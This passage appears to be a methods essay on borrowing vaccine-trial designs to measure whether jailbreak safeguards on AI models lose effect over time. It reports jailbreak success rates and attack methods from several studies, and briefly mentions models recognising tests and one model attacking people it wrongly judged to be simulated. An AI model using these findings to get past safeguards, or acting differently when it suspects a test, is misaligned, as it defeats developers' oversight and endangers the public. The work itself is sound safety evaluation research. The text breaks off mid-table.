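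The old safeguard's row is necessary even though its two figures happen to be equal here, because a rise in that row would change the later efficacy figures, as in the four-arm trial.

These figures also have sampling error, which depends mainly on the number of distinct attacks. Suppose each set contains 100 attacks, and each attack either always works or always fails against a given snapshot. The rise from 10% to 24% on the original snapshot would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 24 percentage points, and more tries per attack would not narrow it. Piet and colleagues' dataset contains about 3,900 jailbreak prompts, but 3,000 of them are random draws from 76 distinct jailbreaks. Comparisons between snapshots are usually more precise than comparisons between dates, because the same attacks run against both snapshots.

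### What tests over time have found

Piet and colleagues' experiment, in which a frozen detector missed more jailbreaks as the attacks changed, fills one row of such a grid. They also tested a version of the detector that was retrained each week on its own past judgments. In the final month, the frozen detector caught 94.5% of jailbreaks and the retrained one caught 99.7%. Both wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts. Keeping that rate equal makes the comparison fair, because a detector can catch more jailbreaks by flagging more harmless prompts.

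How fast protection seems to fade depends on which attacks testers include. Piet and colleagues limited their dataset to reusable, single-message jailbreaks written by people, and these changed slowly. When they tried two automated methods that the dataset had left out, the retrained detector caught only 10% of the attacks that produced harmful output for one method and 14% for the other. They also partly simulated the daily mix of attacks, assuming that half of users pick a jailbreak by its total votes and half by how fast its votes are rising. The dataset is therefore better evidence that attacks change than of how quickly they change.

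An older study, *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), kept the attacks fixed and changed the model. It collected jailbreak prompts that people had posted online and ran them against three date-stamped versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. The success rates below are for 55 prompts from the largest groups of related jailbreaks.

| GPT-3.5 version, 2023 | Questions with no jailbreak | Average of the 55 prompts | Most effective prompt |
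|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The first column is high because the questions include subjects such as legal advice and political lobbying, which the model often answered without any jailbreak. The November version had become much better at refusing these particular jailbreak prompts but not stricter in general, since the first column hardly changed. It even refused when Shen and colleagues used the prompts to ask for the sum of 1 and 1, and they suspected an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the jailbreak text.

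Small changes in wording undid much of the improvement. When Shen and colleagues altered 10% of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. Altering 5% of the words across all the prompts raised the average from 10.3% to 38.8%, after about seven rewrites per prompt. These figures are for the November version only. A full grid would also need the reworded prompts tested on the March version, with the same number of rewrites, because some of the rise may come from the extra tries.

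Chu and colleagues tested jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks. Jailbreaks written by people, and most of those that disguise a request, lost much of their effect on GPT-3.5 when its name began to point to a newer version in February 2024. Two automated methods that reword a prompt in response to the model's answers lost much less of their effect. GPT-4's name pointed to the same version throughout, and its results changed little.

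*JailMeter* (2026) covers more models, testing 11 attack methods on 12 Llama and GPT models with one grader. Attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, but all the methods were already public, and developers may have trained the newer models to resist them. Attacks also succeeded less often on some smaller models than on larger ones, because the smaller models could not follow complicated attack instructions and gave useless answers. To avoid mistaking weak ability for protection, a developer can give each snapshot some harmless tasks of similar difficulty.

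Other researchers measure the effort needed to find a new jailbreak. The UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, in line with the figures Davies reported. The testers presumably gained experience between the two tests, so retesting the older model might show an even larger difference.

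Timm and colleagues, writing for the safety organisation FAR.AI, estimate how much it costs to find a universal jailbreak. In June and July 2026 they tried 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques on several models, and counted a combination as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one field. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, even after an expert assembled another 500 combinations.

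They also tested some of these models' predecessors. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In every other field, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had none, like their successors. A result of zero for both generations can't show whether protection rose or fell, so a replay needs some attacks strong enough to succeed sometimes.

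Franco's study gives the clearest recent example of a newer model resisting attacks less well than an older one. It tested three models with the same 7,826 harmful requests and two attack methods. The attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time on Opus 4.8, 2.72% on Fable 5 and 8.19% on Fable 5.1, the newest. Most of the difference between the two Fable models came from a method that rewords a request persuasively and sends it once, which succeeded 0.42% of the time on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1.

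However, the attacks had changed as well as the target. An AI model wrote the prompts, and Franco replaced it with a newer one before testing Fable 5.1. The results therefore cover only two of the four possible pairings, the older target with the older attacker and the newer target with the newer attacker. Franco acknowledges the problem and says that rerunning Fable 5 with the newer attacker would resolve this, but has not done so.

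Franco argues that a stronger attacker would have raised success about equally for both methods, whereas the increase was much larger for persuasion. This argument is weak because persuasion sends a single prompt, so it depends more on how well the attacker writes than a method that can make up for poor writing by trying many prompts. Better evidence for Franco's view is that the search method's success on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, which a stronger attacker would not explain.

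The ranking also depends partly on the grading rule. Franco had five AI judges score each apparent success and required four to agree. If two had been enough, Opus 4.8 would have done slightly worse than Fable 5.1, at 9.91% against 9.75%. Fable 5 did best under every rule. Because Franco kept each judge's verdict, anyone with the data can apply a different rule without rerunning the attacks.

Dropping the attempts that got no reply also narrows the gap between the models. Fable 5 answered 56.1% of attempts and Fable 5.1 answered 76.4%. Among answered attempts, the many-prompt method succeeded 9.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1, compared with 5.0% and 8.8% among all attempts. Franco concludes that much of Fable 5's advantage against this method came from declining to reply. But the two models may have answered different requests, so comparing only answered attempts has the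 same weakness as a hazard ratio among people who are still uninfected. Measures of protection should keep all attempts in the denominator.

### What a replay misses

Replaying stored attacks doesn't show how attackers would have adapted to a different system. In the two-by-two example, 24% of late attacks beat the original snapshot, but the success rate might have been higher if the developer had never updated the system. The late attackers were working against the updated system. If the original had stayed in service, they would have looked for its weaknesses instead.

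Franco's results show that responsive attacks can succeed far more often than fixed ones. Fixed templates succeeded in 0.17% of 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% of as many attempts on Fable 5. The method that searches through many prompts, using the model's replies as a guide, succeeded 8.5% and 5.0% of the time, respectively. A developer who replayed only the templates would have found almost complete protection. Having testers write new attacks against each snapshot for a fixed time would be closer to real conditions, though the testers may not learn as real attackers do.

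Published attacks may also end up in a later model's training data. Piet and colleagues say that providers use known jailbreaks in safety training, and Timm and colleagues adapted public prompts rather than copying them because they expected providers to have patched the exact wording. A low success rate for early attacks on an updated snapshot may therefore show only that the developer trained on those attacks. To check, a developer can keep part of each set of attacks private from the day it collects them and exclude that part from training. If the published attacks become less successful and the private ones don't, the system has learned the examples without gaining much protection against similar attacks. Outside testers find it harder to keep attacks private because the provider receives every prompt they send to a hosted model.

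*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that let monitors catch an AI system's misbehaviour are weakening. A related difficulty for replays is that some models can recognise a test, though this may not change what they do. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the blogger cheema cites an Anthropic audit in which awareness of a test affected a specific choice in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The blogger complains that Anthropic says little about the size or direction of this effect.

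A model that suspects it is being tested could bias a replay in either direction. It might refuse more often, so that the replay overstates protection, or help more readily because it treats the situation as unreal, so that the replay understates it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran a security incident in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked people while reasoning, without good grounds, that those people were simulated. These audits and simulations did not involve jailbreaks, so they don't show how large the effect would be in a jailbreak replay.

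An unchanged snapshot given an unchanged prompt is as likely to recognise a test in July as in January, so test recognition doesn't undermine the frozen-model argument. It can, however, distort comparisons between different snapshots or different attacks. If recognition cut every success rate by the same proportion, efficacy would stay the same. But if newer snapshots recognise tests more often, and refuse more when they do, an update could seem to improve protection without doing so for real users. A developer can check for this by taking attacks seen in live use and replaying them on the same snapshot, with the full conversation and the original settings. If the replayed attacks succeed less often than the live ones did, the sandbox results overstate the protection in live use.

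## Randomising who gets a safeguard and when

A replay can't show how real attackers would have behaved against a different safeguard. To find that out, a developer has to assign the new safeguard at random to some live accounts and not others. Without random assignment, the groups may differ in ways unrelated to the safeguard.

Even careful tests with hired attackers have this problem. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared Anthropic's previous classifiers with a newer one that reads each reply together with the prompt. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older system over 695,000 queries and 2 in the newer one over 226,000, so the rate per query roughly halved. But they sent the older system about three times as many queries, and the two systems guarded different models. The small counts matter more, because if both systems were equally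 robust, two or fewer of the 15 weaknesses would still turn up in the newer one about a quarter of the time.

Cunningham and colleagues also ran their final system in shadow on live traffic, scoring real conversations without blocking any. It flagged 0.05% of the traffic, while an earlier version had refused 0.38%. A shadow run shows how often a safeguard would interrupt ordinary users, but not how attackers would respond to it, because they never encounter it.

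### A parallel trial

In the simplest live design, the developer randomly assigns accounts to the patched arm or the comparison arm, leaves them there and counts successful attacks in each interval. Because both arms run over the same period, a better attack tool that appears in March is available to attackers in both, and the comparison arm shows how much it weakens the old safeguard. Halloran (2024), in *Designs for Vaccine Studies*, says that judging waning would be straightforward if everyone in a vaccine trial kept their original assignment. That is a little optimistic, since depletion still distorts the later hazard ratios, but no other design gives such a direct comparison.

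A parallel trial can still mislead developers about what happens after full release. If only 1% of accounts have the patch, few attackers will study it, and its weaknesses may take longer to appear than if everyone had it. Vaccine trials have a similar limitation. Halloran explains that widespread vaccination can also protect unvaccinated people by reducing transmission, and that researchers need to compare whole populations to measure this effect. A developer should therefore report what share of accounts had the patch.

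### Giving the comparison arm the patch later

Once a trial has shown that a vaccine works, researchers can't easily justify leaving the placebo group unvaccinated. *A Deferred-Vaccination Design to Assess Durability of COVID-19 Vaccine Effect* (Follmann, Fintzi and colleagues, 2021) shows how to keep measuring efficacy after the placebo group is vaccinated. Researchers then compare people vaccinated early with people vaccinated late. If the early group now has more infections, protection has waned.

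The method also estimates how many infections an unvaccinated group would have had. Let RR₁ be the ratio of infections in the original vaccine group to those in the original placebo group before the switch, and RR₂ the same ratio after it. With groups of equal size, efficacy in the second period is

VE₂ = 1 – RR₁ × RR₂.

The first two columns below are Follmann and colleagues' own examples. The third is an invented safeguard trial with 10,000 accounts in each arm.

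| | Vaccine, little waning | Vaccine, severe waning | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1, early group | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Period 1, late group (not yet protected) | 125 | 125 | 400 |
| Period 2, early group | 41 | 53 | 240 |
| Period 2, late group (now protected) | 39 | 9 | 240 |
| Inferred count with no switch | 195 | 45 | 960 |
| Inferred efficacy in period 2 | 79% | –18% | 75% |

In the first column, the late group has 39 infections soon after vaccination. The vaccine cut infections to a fifth in period 1, so an unvaccinated group would have had about 5 × 39, or 195. The early group's 41 infections then imply an efficacy of 79%, close to the original 80%. In the second column, the early group has nearly six times as many infections as the late group, which is clear evidence of waning. The evidence that the vaccine has become harmful is much weaker, because the confidence interval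 for the efficacy estimate of –18% runs from –209% to 51%.

The calculation assumes that people vaccinated late get the same initial benefit as those vaccinated early. This is reasonable for a vaccine, because a stored dose doesn't weaken when other people are vaccinated, but it fails for a patch that attackers have been studying in public. In the third column, someone publishes a jailbreak that works against the patch, and the old safeguard would still have let through 400 attackers in period 2. The patch's true efficacy has fallen from 75% to 40%. But the jailbreak works equally well from accounts in both groups, so RR₂ is 1 and the formula still gives 75%.

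Follmann and colleagues describe the same limitation for new virus variants. If a variant appears only in period 2 and infects both groups equally, efficacy against it could be either high or close to zero, because both would fit the data. A developer can avoid the problem by keeping a random part of the comparison arm on the old safeguard. In the invented trial, 1,000 such accounts would produce about 40 successes, far fewer than the 96 the formula implies.

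Follmann and colleagues expected depletion to cause little bias in COVID-19 trials, where perhaps 1% to 5% of participants fall ill. With AI accounts, depletion could bias the results even when the overall success rate is lower than that. If 200 of 100,000 accounts belong to skilled attackers, all 200 could succeed and leave the count with an overall success rate of only 0.2%.

### Random start dates

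An earlier version of the paper, *Assessing Durability of Vaccine Effect Following Blinded Crossover* (2020), mentions that researchers could also randomise when people switch. In *Depletion of Susceptibles Bias in Analyses of Intra-season Waning* (2020), Ray, Lewis and colleagues propose an influenza trial based entirely on random vaccination dates. As Janvin and Stensrud describe it, researchers would vaccinate each participant in a random week between August and November, then compare infections in early and late recipients.

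Lipsitch and colleagues suggest randomly assigning participants to one of two vaccination dates, such as 1 September and 15 October, and comparing the groups on the same calendar days. Both groups then face the same strains at the same level of circulation, so a higher infection rate in the early group points to waning. They prove that the depletion of vulnerable participants cannot create false waning in this design if everyone is vaccinated before the flu season starts. If protection does wane, the design understates the loss, because infection depletes the early group's vulnerable members faster. In one of their examples, half the participants have ten times the risk of the other half, and the true hazard in the late group is half that in the early group. By the time 45% of participants have been infected, the estimated hazard ratio is 0.60 instead of 0.50.

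Jailbreak attempts have no off-season. If some accounts stay on the old safeguard while attackers are active, its weaker protection depletes them faster, and the comparison can suggest waning where there is none. In Example A, the patch never weakened. Suppose one group of 10,000 attackers gets the patch in month 1 and another gets it in month 2:

| Month 2, both groups patched | Patched in month 1 | Patched in month 2 |
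|---|---|---|
| Attackers still counted | 9,320 | 8,640 |
| Skilled attackers among them | 1,400 | 800 |
| Successes | 499 | 318 |
| Hazard | 5.4% | 3.7% |

The group with the older patch has a hazard about 45% higher, which looks like a substantial loss of protection after one month.

The influenza solution doesn't work well for AI safeguards. A person's immunity can fade without any exposure to the virus, so researchers can vaccinate everyone before the season and still observe waning. Attackers, however, learn about a patch largely by attacking it. If nobody made an attempt until both groups had the patch, the early group would have had no chance to learn from its failures. A developer could instead count every account that achieves a jailbreak in month 2, including those that had already succeeded in month 1. In Example A, this count is 680 accounts in each group, provided that attackers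 keep trying after they succeed and the developer hasn't banned them.

Random start dates can show the effects of learning within an account and of a safeguard that responds to the account's history. They can't show the effects of attackers learning from each other, because a shared jailbreak works equally well from every account that has the safeguard.

### Random release dates for equivalent safeguards

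To measure shared learning, the developer has to randomise when safeguards become public. It can do this by extending the earlier design, which had one released and one private safeguard, to a series. The developer builds several equally strong safeguards before releasing any, so that none is trained on later attacks. It then releases them in random order, perhaps one every three months. Random order keeps time since release from being linked to quality, as it would be if the developer released its best safeguards first.

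At the fourth release, the four safeguards have been public for nine, six, three and zero months. The developer randomly assigns accounts among them for a short period and compares how often attacks succeed against each. All four safeguards face the same attack tools on the same dates, so if attacks succeed steadily more often the longer a safeguard has been public, that would suggest attackers have learned its weaknesses.

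The number of safeguards limits what the developer can conclude, however many accounts take part. Suppose it builds four, releases two at random, and finds six months later that the released pair are the two weakest. There are six ways to choose two safeguards from four, so this would happen one time in six even if publicity had no effect. If it built eight and released four, the chance that those four would be the weakest is one in 70.

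Pairing probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity) with small classifiers that read the text is one promising way to get safeguards that are equally strong but have different weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues found that the two did about equally well on stored jailbreaks and seemed to pick up different signals. But proving that two safeguards are equally strong takes a lot of testing. Two of the team's systems had almost identical rates of serious weaknesses, 0.00885 and 0.00878 per thousand queries, but those rates are based on only two and five weaknesses, so one system could be several times as vulnerable as the other.

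### Running the trial

A developer can randomise groups of linked accounts instead of organisations. Halloran describes an Ebola trial in West Africa in which researchers listed each confirmed patient's contacts and those people's contacts, then randomly assigned the whole cluster to vaccination immediately or 21 days later. From the tenth day after assignment, 16 people in the delayed clusters fell ill and nobody vaccinated in the immediate clusters did. A developer could start from a confirmed, low-severity jailbreak, find the accounts linked to it, and randomly assign the whole set to receive a patch immediately or three weeks later. This concentrates the trial on accounts likely to attempt jailbreaks.

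Attackers should not know which arm they are in. Follmann and colleagues worried that people who learned they had received the vaccine would stop wearing masks, while the placebo group would not. Similarly, an attacker who recognises the new safeguard might give up or look for an account without it. The arm cannot always be hidden. In *Safety and immunogenicity of the LC16m8 vaccine against mpox*, a trial in Colombia, the vaccine left a recognisable mark on the skin. Attackers can likewise recognise a safeguard from what it blocks, but the developer can at least use the same refusal message in both arms.

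In a trial, the developer could hide which version of a safeguard each account has without hiding that the safeguard exists. It could tell users that safeguards vary between accounts and show them every block. By contrast, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that made the model less helpful for developing frontier AI, without telling users when it was active. Anthropic later made the safeguard visible and apologised. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), it said that visible safeguards "can be probed, so they have to be robust", and that it had hidden this one to ship quickly.

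The intervals must cover the same dates in both arms and be short enough to show a change. If efficacy falls steadily from 80% to 40% over six months, a single figure for the whole period will be around 60%, well above the 40% at the end.

Banning accounts creates the same problem for a jailbreak trial as dropout does for a vaccine trial, because it removes people the trial needs to follow. *Durability of protection and immunogenicity of AZD1222 (ChAdOx1 nCoV-19) COVID-19 vaccine* reports that 76% of the placebo group and 18% of the vaccine group got a COVID-19 vaccine outside the trial. Participants were followed for a median of 82 days without an outside vaccine in the placebo group and 201 days in the vaccine group. FOX Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that Anthropic responded to suspected misuse by banning accounts and strengthening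 its safeguards. Strengthening safeguards during a trial would also change the treatment being tested.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 attackers succeed in the comparison arm. In the patched arm, which also has 1,000 attackers, the new classifier's alerts lead the developer to ban 300 before they succeed, and 100 of the other 700 succeed. Efficacy is 50% if the analysis counts everyone and 29% if it leaves out the banned attackers. The 50% figure is better because it keeps the randomised groups intact, but it combines the effects of the safeguard and the bans. To measure the safeguard alone, the developer would have to apply the same banning rule in both arms, using a monitor that doesn't depend on the new classifier.

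The same monitor should also look for successes. If the developer relies on the new classifier to find them, the developer will miss the jailbreaks that the classifier failed to recognise. In another invented trial, 200 attackers beat the old safeguard and 100 beat the new one, so true efficacy is 50%. The monitor finds 90% of the successes in the comparison arm but only 50% in the patched arm, so measured efficacy is 72%. Six months later, analysts have learned to recognise the new jailbreaks and find 90% in both arms, so measured efficacy drops to 50% although the safeguard works as well as before.

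A comparison arm can also end up with no logs. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting that turned off blocking for Anthropic's contractors also turned off logging. The company later had a model search the original transcripts. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, most of them from the company's own teams or deliberate testing. A developer running a trial should keep full transcripts from both arms and have one grader score them without knowing which arm each came from. Having people read a sample from each arm would show whether the grader makes more mistakes in one than in the other.

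### Leaving some accounts with weaker protection

Volunteers in a vaccine trial consent to the risk of receiving a placebo. In a safeguard trial, an attacker in the comparison arm could get help with a weapon and harm people who never consented. Consent from account holders therefore isn't enough to justify a developer keeping a weaker safeguard in service.

Keeping the trial short is one way to limit the risk. The mpox researchers in Colombia delayed vaccination by 42 days. This gave them a randomised comparison without permanently denying anyone the vaccine, and it fitted the limited schedule for giving out doses. A developer that can't update every account at once can likewise choose the order at random, and nobody waits longer than they would have anyway.

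A trial of a few weeks can't measure protection after six months, but a software developer can run a second trial then. The developer could compare the old and new safeguards for two weeks at release, give everyone the new one, and six months later return a small random group to the old one for another two weeks. Vaccine researchers can't do this, because they can't remove a vaccine from someone's body. Since every account would have the same safeguard between the trials, depletion during that time would affect both arms of the second trial equally. In Example A, both trials would correctly give an efficacy of 50%. The mix of attackers could still change between the trials, which would matter if the new safeguard works better against some attackers than others.

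The developer could also restrict the trial to less serious kinds of misuse, such as writing spam, and keep the strongest protection everywhere else. But the results may not apply to attempts to get help with weapons, where attackers may be more patient and the developer may use different classifiers. Alternatively, the developer could compare two safeguards it considers adequate, which avoids knowingly giving anyone worse protection. Successful attacks would then be rare in both arms, so the trial would need many more accounts.

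AI developers already introduce safeguards in stages. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, lists staged deployment as one way to control access to a model. In a 2025 document, Anthropic says it lets some users work without its classifiers. Those users can't serve as a control group because Anthropic didn't choose them at random and they probably differ from other users. Public descriptions of a randomised holdout group for a jailbreak safeguard are hard to find, though developers may run such trials privately.

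Randomising is easier when a developer replaces a strict safeguard with a looser one. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then introduced a narrower classifier that cut these blocks by about 85% in its tests. If Anthropic had kept a random group of accounts on the original classifier for comparison, that group would probably have had the stronger protection. Users in the group with harmless biology questions would have had to put up with the extra blocks for longer.

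## Testing whether the effect has stayed constant

A developer may have only an ordinary two-arm trial and a monthly count of each arm's successes, without random release dates or testers who waited six months. Perényi and colleagues (*American Journal of Epidemiology*, 2026) designed a test for such data that compares the incidence ratios of two intervals. An incidence ratio is the share of the patched arm that first succeeds during an interval, divided by the same share of the comparison arm. Unlike in a hazard ratio, both shares are fractions of the whole arm.

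### The null hypothesis and four assumptions

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a precise claim that the data may contradict. Perényi and colleagues could have used the claim that the challenge effect is the same in both intervals. They chose a stronger claim about every individual, which statisticians call a sharp null hypothesis. For an attacker in arm a, let Y₁(a, e₁ = 1) be the result of an attempt in month 1, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Let Y₂(a, e₁ = 0, e₂ = 1) be the result if the same attacker holds off in month 1 and attempts in month 2. The null hypothesis is that, for every attacker and in both arms,

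Y₁(a, e₁ = 1) = Y₂(a, e₁ = 0, e₂ = 1).

Under the null hypothesis, each attacker would get the same result against a given safeguard in month 2 as in month 1. Each attacker therefore has one fixed type for the whole trial: able to beat both safeguards, only the old one, only the new one, or neither. If abilities could change, any of these four types in month 1 could be followed by any of the four in month 2, giving 16 combinations. The null hypothesis allows only the four in which the type stays the same.

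The challenge effect could stay constant even if the null hypothesis were false, because some attackers might lose the ability to beat the new safeguard while an equal number gained it. Perényi and colleagues consider such an exact balance unlikely, so they treat rejecting the null hypothesis as evidence that the challenge effect has changed.

The test also needs four assumptions. In the table, E₁ and E₂ show whether an attacker makes an attempt in months 1 and 2, respectively, and y₁ = 0 means the attacker does not succeed in month 1.

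| Assumption | In symbols | What could break it in a safeguard trial |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody succeeds without an attempt | If E₁ = 0 then Y₁ = 0, and likewise in month 2 | A grader that mistakes harmless conversations for jailbreaks |
| A failed attempt changes nothing later | Y₂(a, e₁ = 1, y₁ = 0, e₂ = 1) = Y₂(a, e₁ = 0, y₁ = 0, e₂ = 1) | Attackers who learn from their failures |
| The arm does not affect who attempts | E₁(a = 1) = E₁(a = 0), and E₂(a = 1, e₁ = 0) = E₂(a = 0, e₁ = 0) | Attackers who recognise the new safeguard and give up |
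| Attempting is unrelated to ability | E₁ is independent of Y₁(a, e₁), and E₂(a, e₁ = 0) of Y₂(a, e₁ = 0, e₂); given E₂(a, e₁ = 0), E₁ is also independent of Y₂(a, e₁ = 0) | Skilled attackers who attempt more often |

In a vaccine trial, an exposure that seems to fail can still affect later outcomes if it causes a mild, unnoticed infection that leaves the person immune. The assumption about arms is plausible if attackers cannot tell which arm they are in. It allows attackers who succeed in month 1 to stop trying, because its second equation concerns only attackers who made no attempt in that month. Like most vaccine analyses, the test also treats participants as independent, but attackers who share jailbreaks are not independent.

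The assumption that attempting is unrelated to ability is probably the weakest one for safeguards, because people who know a working method have more reason to try. The assumption allows some attackers to attempt more often than others, and the same people to attempt in both months, as long as these patterns are unrelated to skill. Suppose instead that, among the invented attackers of Example B, 80% of those who can beat both safeguards make an attempt each month, compared with 40% of everyone else. In month 1, 800 attackers succeed in the patched arm and 2,000 in the comparison arm, an incidence ratio of 0.40. In month 2, 160 and 880 succeed, a ratio of 0.18. Protection appears to rise from 60% to 82%, although nobody's ability has changed and the challenge effect is 75% throughout.

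Perényi and colleagues suggest reducing this problem by running the test within groups of participants who share measured characteristics, such as age, and correcting for the number of tests. To look for any unmeasured differences that remain, they suggest examining infections that the vaccine does not target, since the vaccine cannot directly cause a difference in them. A developer could likewise track a kind of misuse that both safeguards handle identically.

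### Why the two incidence ratios must match

Let s₁ be the share of attackers who can beat the new safeguard and s₀ the share who can beat the old one. Let p be the share who attempt an attack in month 1, and q the share who first attempt one in month 2.

In month 1, a success requires both an attempt and the ability to succeed. The two are unrelated, so the share of the patched arm that succeeds is s₁ × p, and the share of the comparison arm is s₀ × p. The arm does not affect who attempts, so p is the same in both arms and cancels, leaving an incidence ratio of s₁/s₀.

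Attackers who made an attempt in month 1 add no first successes in month 2, because they either succeeded already or cannot beat their safeguard. Everyone who first succeeds in month 2 therefore made no attempt in month 1. The shares who first succeed in month 2 are s₁ × q and s₀ × q, so the incidence ratio is again s₁/s₀. Because q cancels too, the ratio stays the same even if attempts become more or less common in month 2.

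For the hazard ratio, the attackers still counted in month 2 are a share 1 – s₁p of the patched arm and 1 – s₀p of the comparison arm. This gives

HR₂ = (s₁/s₀) × (1 – s₀p)/(1 – s₁p).

The last factor equals 1 only if the two safeguards are equally good or nobody made an attempt in month 1. In Example B it is 0.80/0.95, which is why efficacy seemed to rise there.

### Running the test on four counts

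Let C₁ and C₂ be the first successes in the comparison arm in months 1 and 2, and P₁ and P₂ those in the patched arm. The test uses the ratio of the two incidence ratios:

R = IR₁/IR₂ = (P₁/C₁) / (P₂/C₂).

The arm sizes cancel, so the developer needs only the four counts, as long as few accounts drop out. If R is 1, the incidence ratio has not changed. If R is below 1, the patched arm had more successes relative to the comparison arm in month 2 than in month 1.

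To allow for chance, the developer takes the natural logarithm of R. Its estimated variance is

1/P₁ + 1/P₂ + 1/C₁ + 1/C₂.

The square root of this variance is the standard error, SE. The 95% confidence interval runs from R × exp(–1.96 × SE) to R × exp(1.96 × SE), and the test rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level if the interval excludes 1.

The variance is this simple because an attacker's first success can fall in only one month. This makes the two counts in each arm slightly negatively correlated, and accounting for this correlation cancels the terms for the arm's size. Perényi and colleagues also give a more cautious formula that assumes the worst possible correlation between the two incidence ratios, but it makes waning harder to detect. With individual records, an analyst can instead use a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the participants.

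The approximate formula is unreliable when any of the four counts is very small and fails when one is zero. In either case, the developer can instead use Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small tables, because the counts form a two-by-two table of arm against month and R is its odds ratio.

### Two vaccine trials

Perényi and colleagues applied the test to the trial of BNT162b2, the Pfizer–BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine, which randomised about 44,000 people. The first interval ran from 11 days after the first dose to two months after the second dose, and the second interval covered the following two months. Janvin and Stensrud had already analysed the same intervals and estimated an efficacy of 95% in the first and 90% in the second, but their limits on the challenge effect were consistent with no waning.

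The new test gives R = 0.48 (95% confidence interval 0.279 to 0.825, p = 0.01), so it rejects the hypothesis that protection stayed constant. When efficacy fell from 95% to 90%, vaccinated people went from having about 5% of the placebo group's infections to about 10%, so the incidence ratio roughly doubled.

The test detects no change in the *Helicobacter pylori* trial in children. The placebo group had 36 infections in the first eight months and 14 more between months 8 and 12, while the vaccine group had 10 and then 4 more. These four counts alone give R = 0.972. Perényi and colleagues also allowed for small differences in follow-up time and report R = 0.977, with a confidence interval from 0.263 to 3.63.

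That interval is too wide to support much of a conclusion about waning. If the first incidence ratio of 0.28 were exactly right, the interval's limits would put efficacy in the later months anywhere from 92% to slightly below zero. Most of the uncertainty comes from the four late infections in the vaccine arm, which contribute 0.25 of the total variance of 0.45. If 11 vaccinated children had caught the infection in those months instead of 4, efficacy would have dropped to about 21%, and the test still would not have rejected constant efficacy.

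The trial's efficacy figures, 72% at month 8 and 71.8% at month 12, are weaker evidence of constant protection than they seem. The later figure covers all 12 months, so most of the infections behind it come from the first eight. Antibody levels did not fall significantly over time, which offers some separate support. The trial also published infections up to month 36, and a test with longer intervals would have more events.

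### Error rates, power and sample size

Perényi and colleagues checked the test on simulated trials with an initial efficacy of 50%. If exposed, a fifth of the participants would catch the infection in either arm, three-fifths only on placebo, and a fifth only on the vaccine. To simulate waning, they made the vaccine stop protecting some of the people it had protected. The share exposed in each interval was 10%, 30% or 90%.

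When protection stayed constant, the test based on the four reciprocal counts wrongly rejected constancy at about the intended 5% rate or less. This was also true when half of the participants sought exposure and half avoided it. The bootstrap detected waning more often, but its false-positive rate was further from 5%. Each rate comes from only 100 simulated trials, so a test with a true error rate of 5% could easily show anything from 1% to 9%.

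A test that compared hazard ratios did about as well when few people were exposed. When many were exposed, its false positive rate did not stay at 5%, and it was no more likely to detect large losses of protection than small ones.

Power, the chance of detecting a real change, depended heavily on the number of infections. With 10% exposure and a small trial, the test almost never detected waning, even when efficacy fell from 50% to 5%. Perényi and colleagues report that with 90% exposure and 1,000 participants, it detected a fall from 50% to 35% in 54% of trials. That figure looks too low. Those settings imply about 360 placebo and 180 vaccine infections in the first interval, then 36 and 72 in the second. With those counts, the variance formula gives a power above 99%. A figure near 54% would fit a trial of about 100 participants.

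A developer can use the same formula to plan a trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true ratio R at the 5% level, the sum of the four reciprocals must be no more than (ln R/2.80)², where 2.80 is 1.96 + 0.84. For R = 0.5 the limit is 0.0612. If the patched arm has m successes in each interval and the comparison arm has 4m, the sum is 2.5/m, so the trial needs about 41 successes per interval in the patched arm and 164 in the comparison arm.

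These planning figures assume steady counts, which a real halving of R would change. But the power is about the same with 131 comparison-arm successes in each interval and patched-arm successes rising from 33 to 66. Detecting smaller changes takes far more data. For R = 0.8, the developer would need about 394 patched-arm successes per interval. By this standard, the *H. pylori* trial was much too small, with only about an 18% chance of detecting a halving.

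The number of accounts needed depends on how often attackers succeed. If 2% of accounts in the comparison arm had their first success in each interval, 164 successes would require 8,200 accounts per arm. At a rate of 0.1%, the same number of successes would require 164,000.

### Three invented trials

The next table applies the test to three invented trials with 10,000 attackers in each arm. Examples A and B are repeated from earlier, and no protection fades in either. Example C starts like Example B, but attackers learn about the patch, including those who have not yet made an attempt. The patch alone had been stopping 3,000 attackers, and in month 2 a third of them can beat it.

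| | Example B | Example C | Example A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 successes, comparison arm | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,360 |
| Month 1 successes, patched arm | 500 | 500 | 680 |
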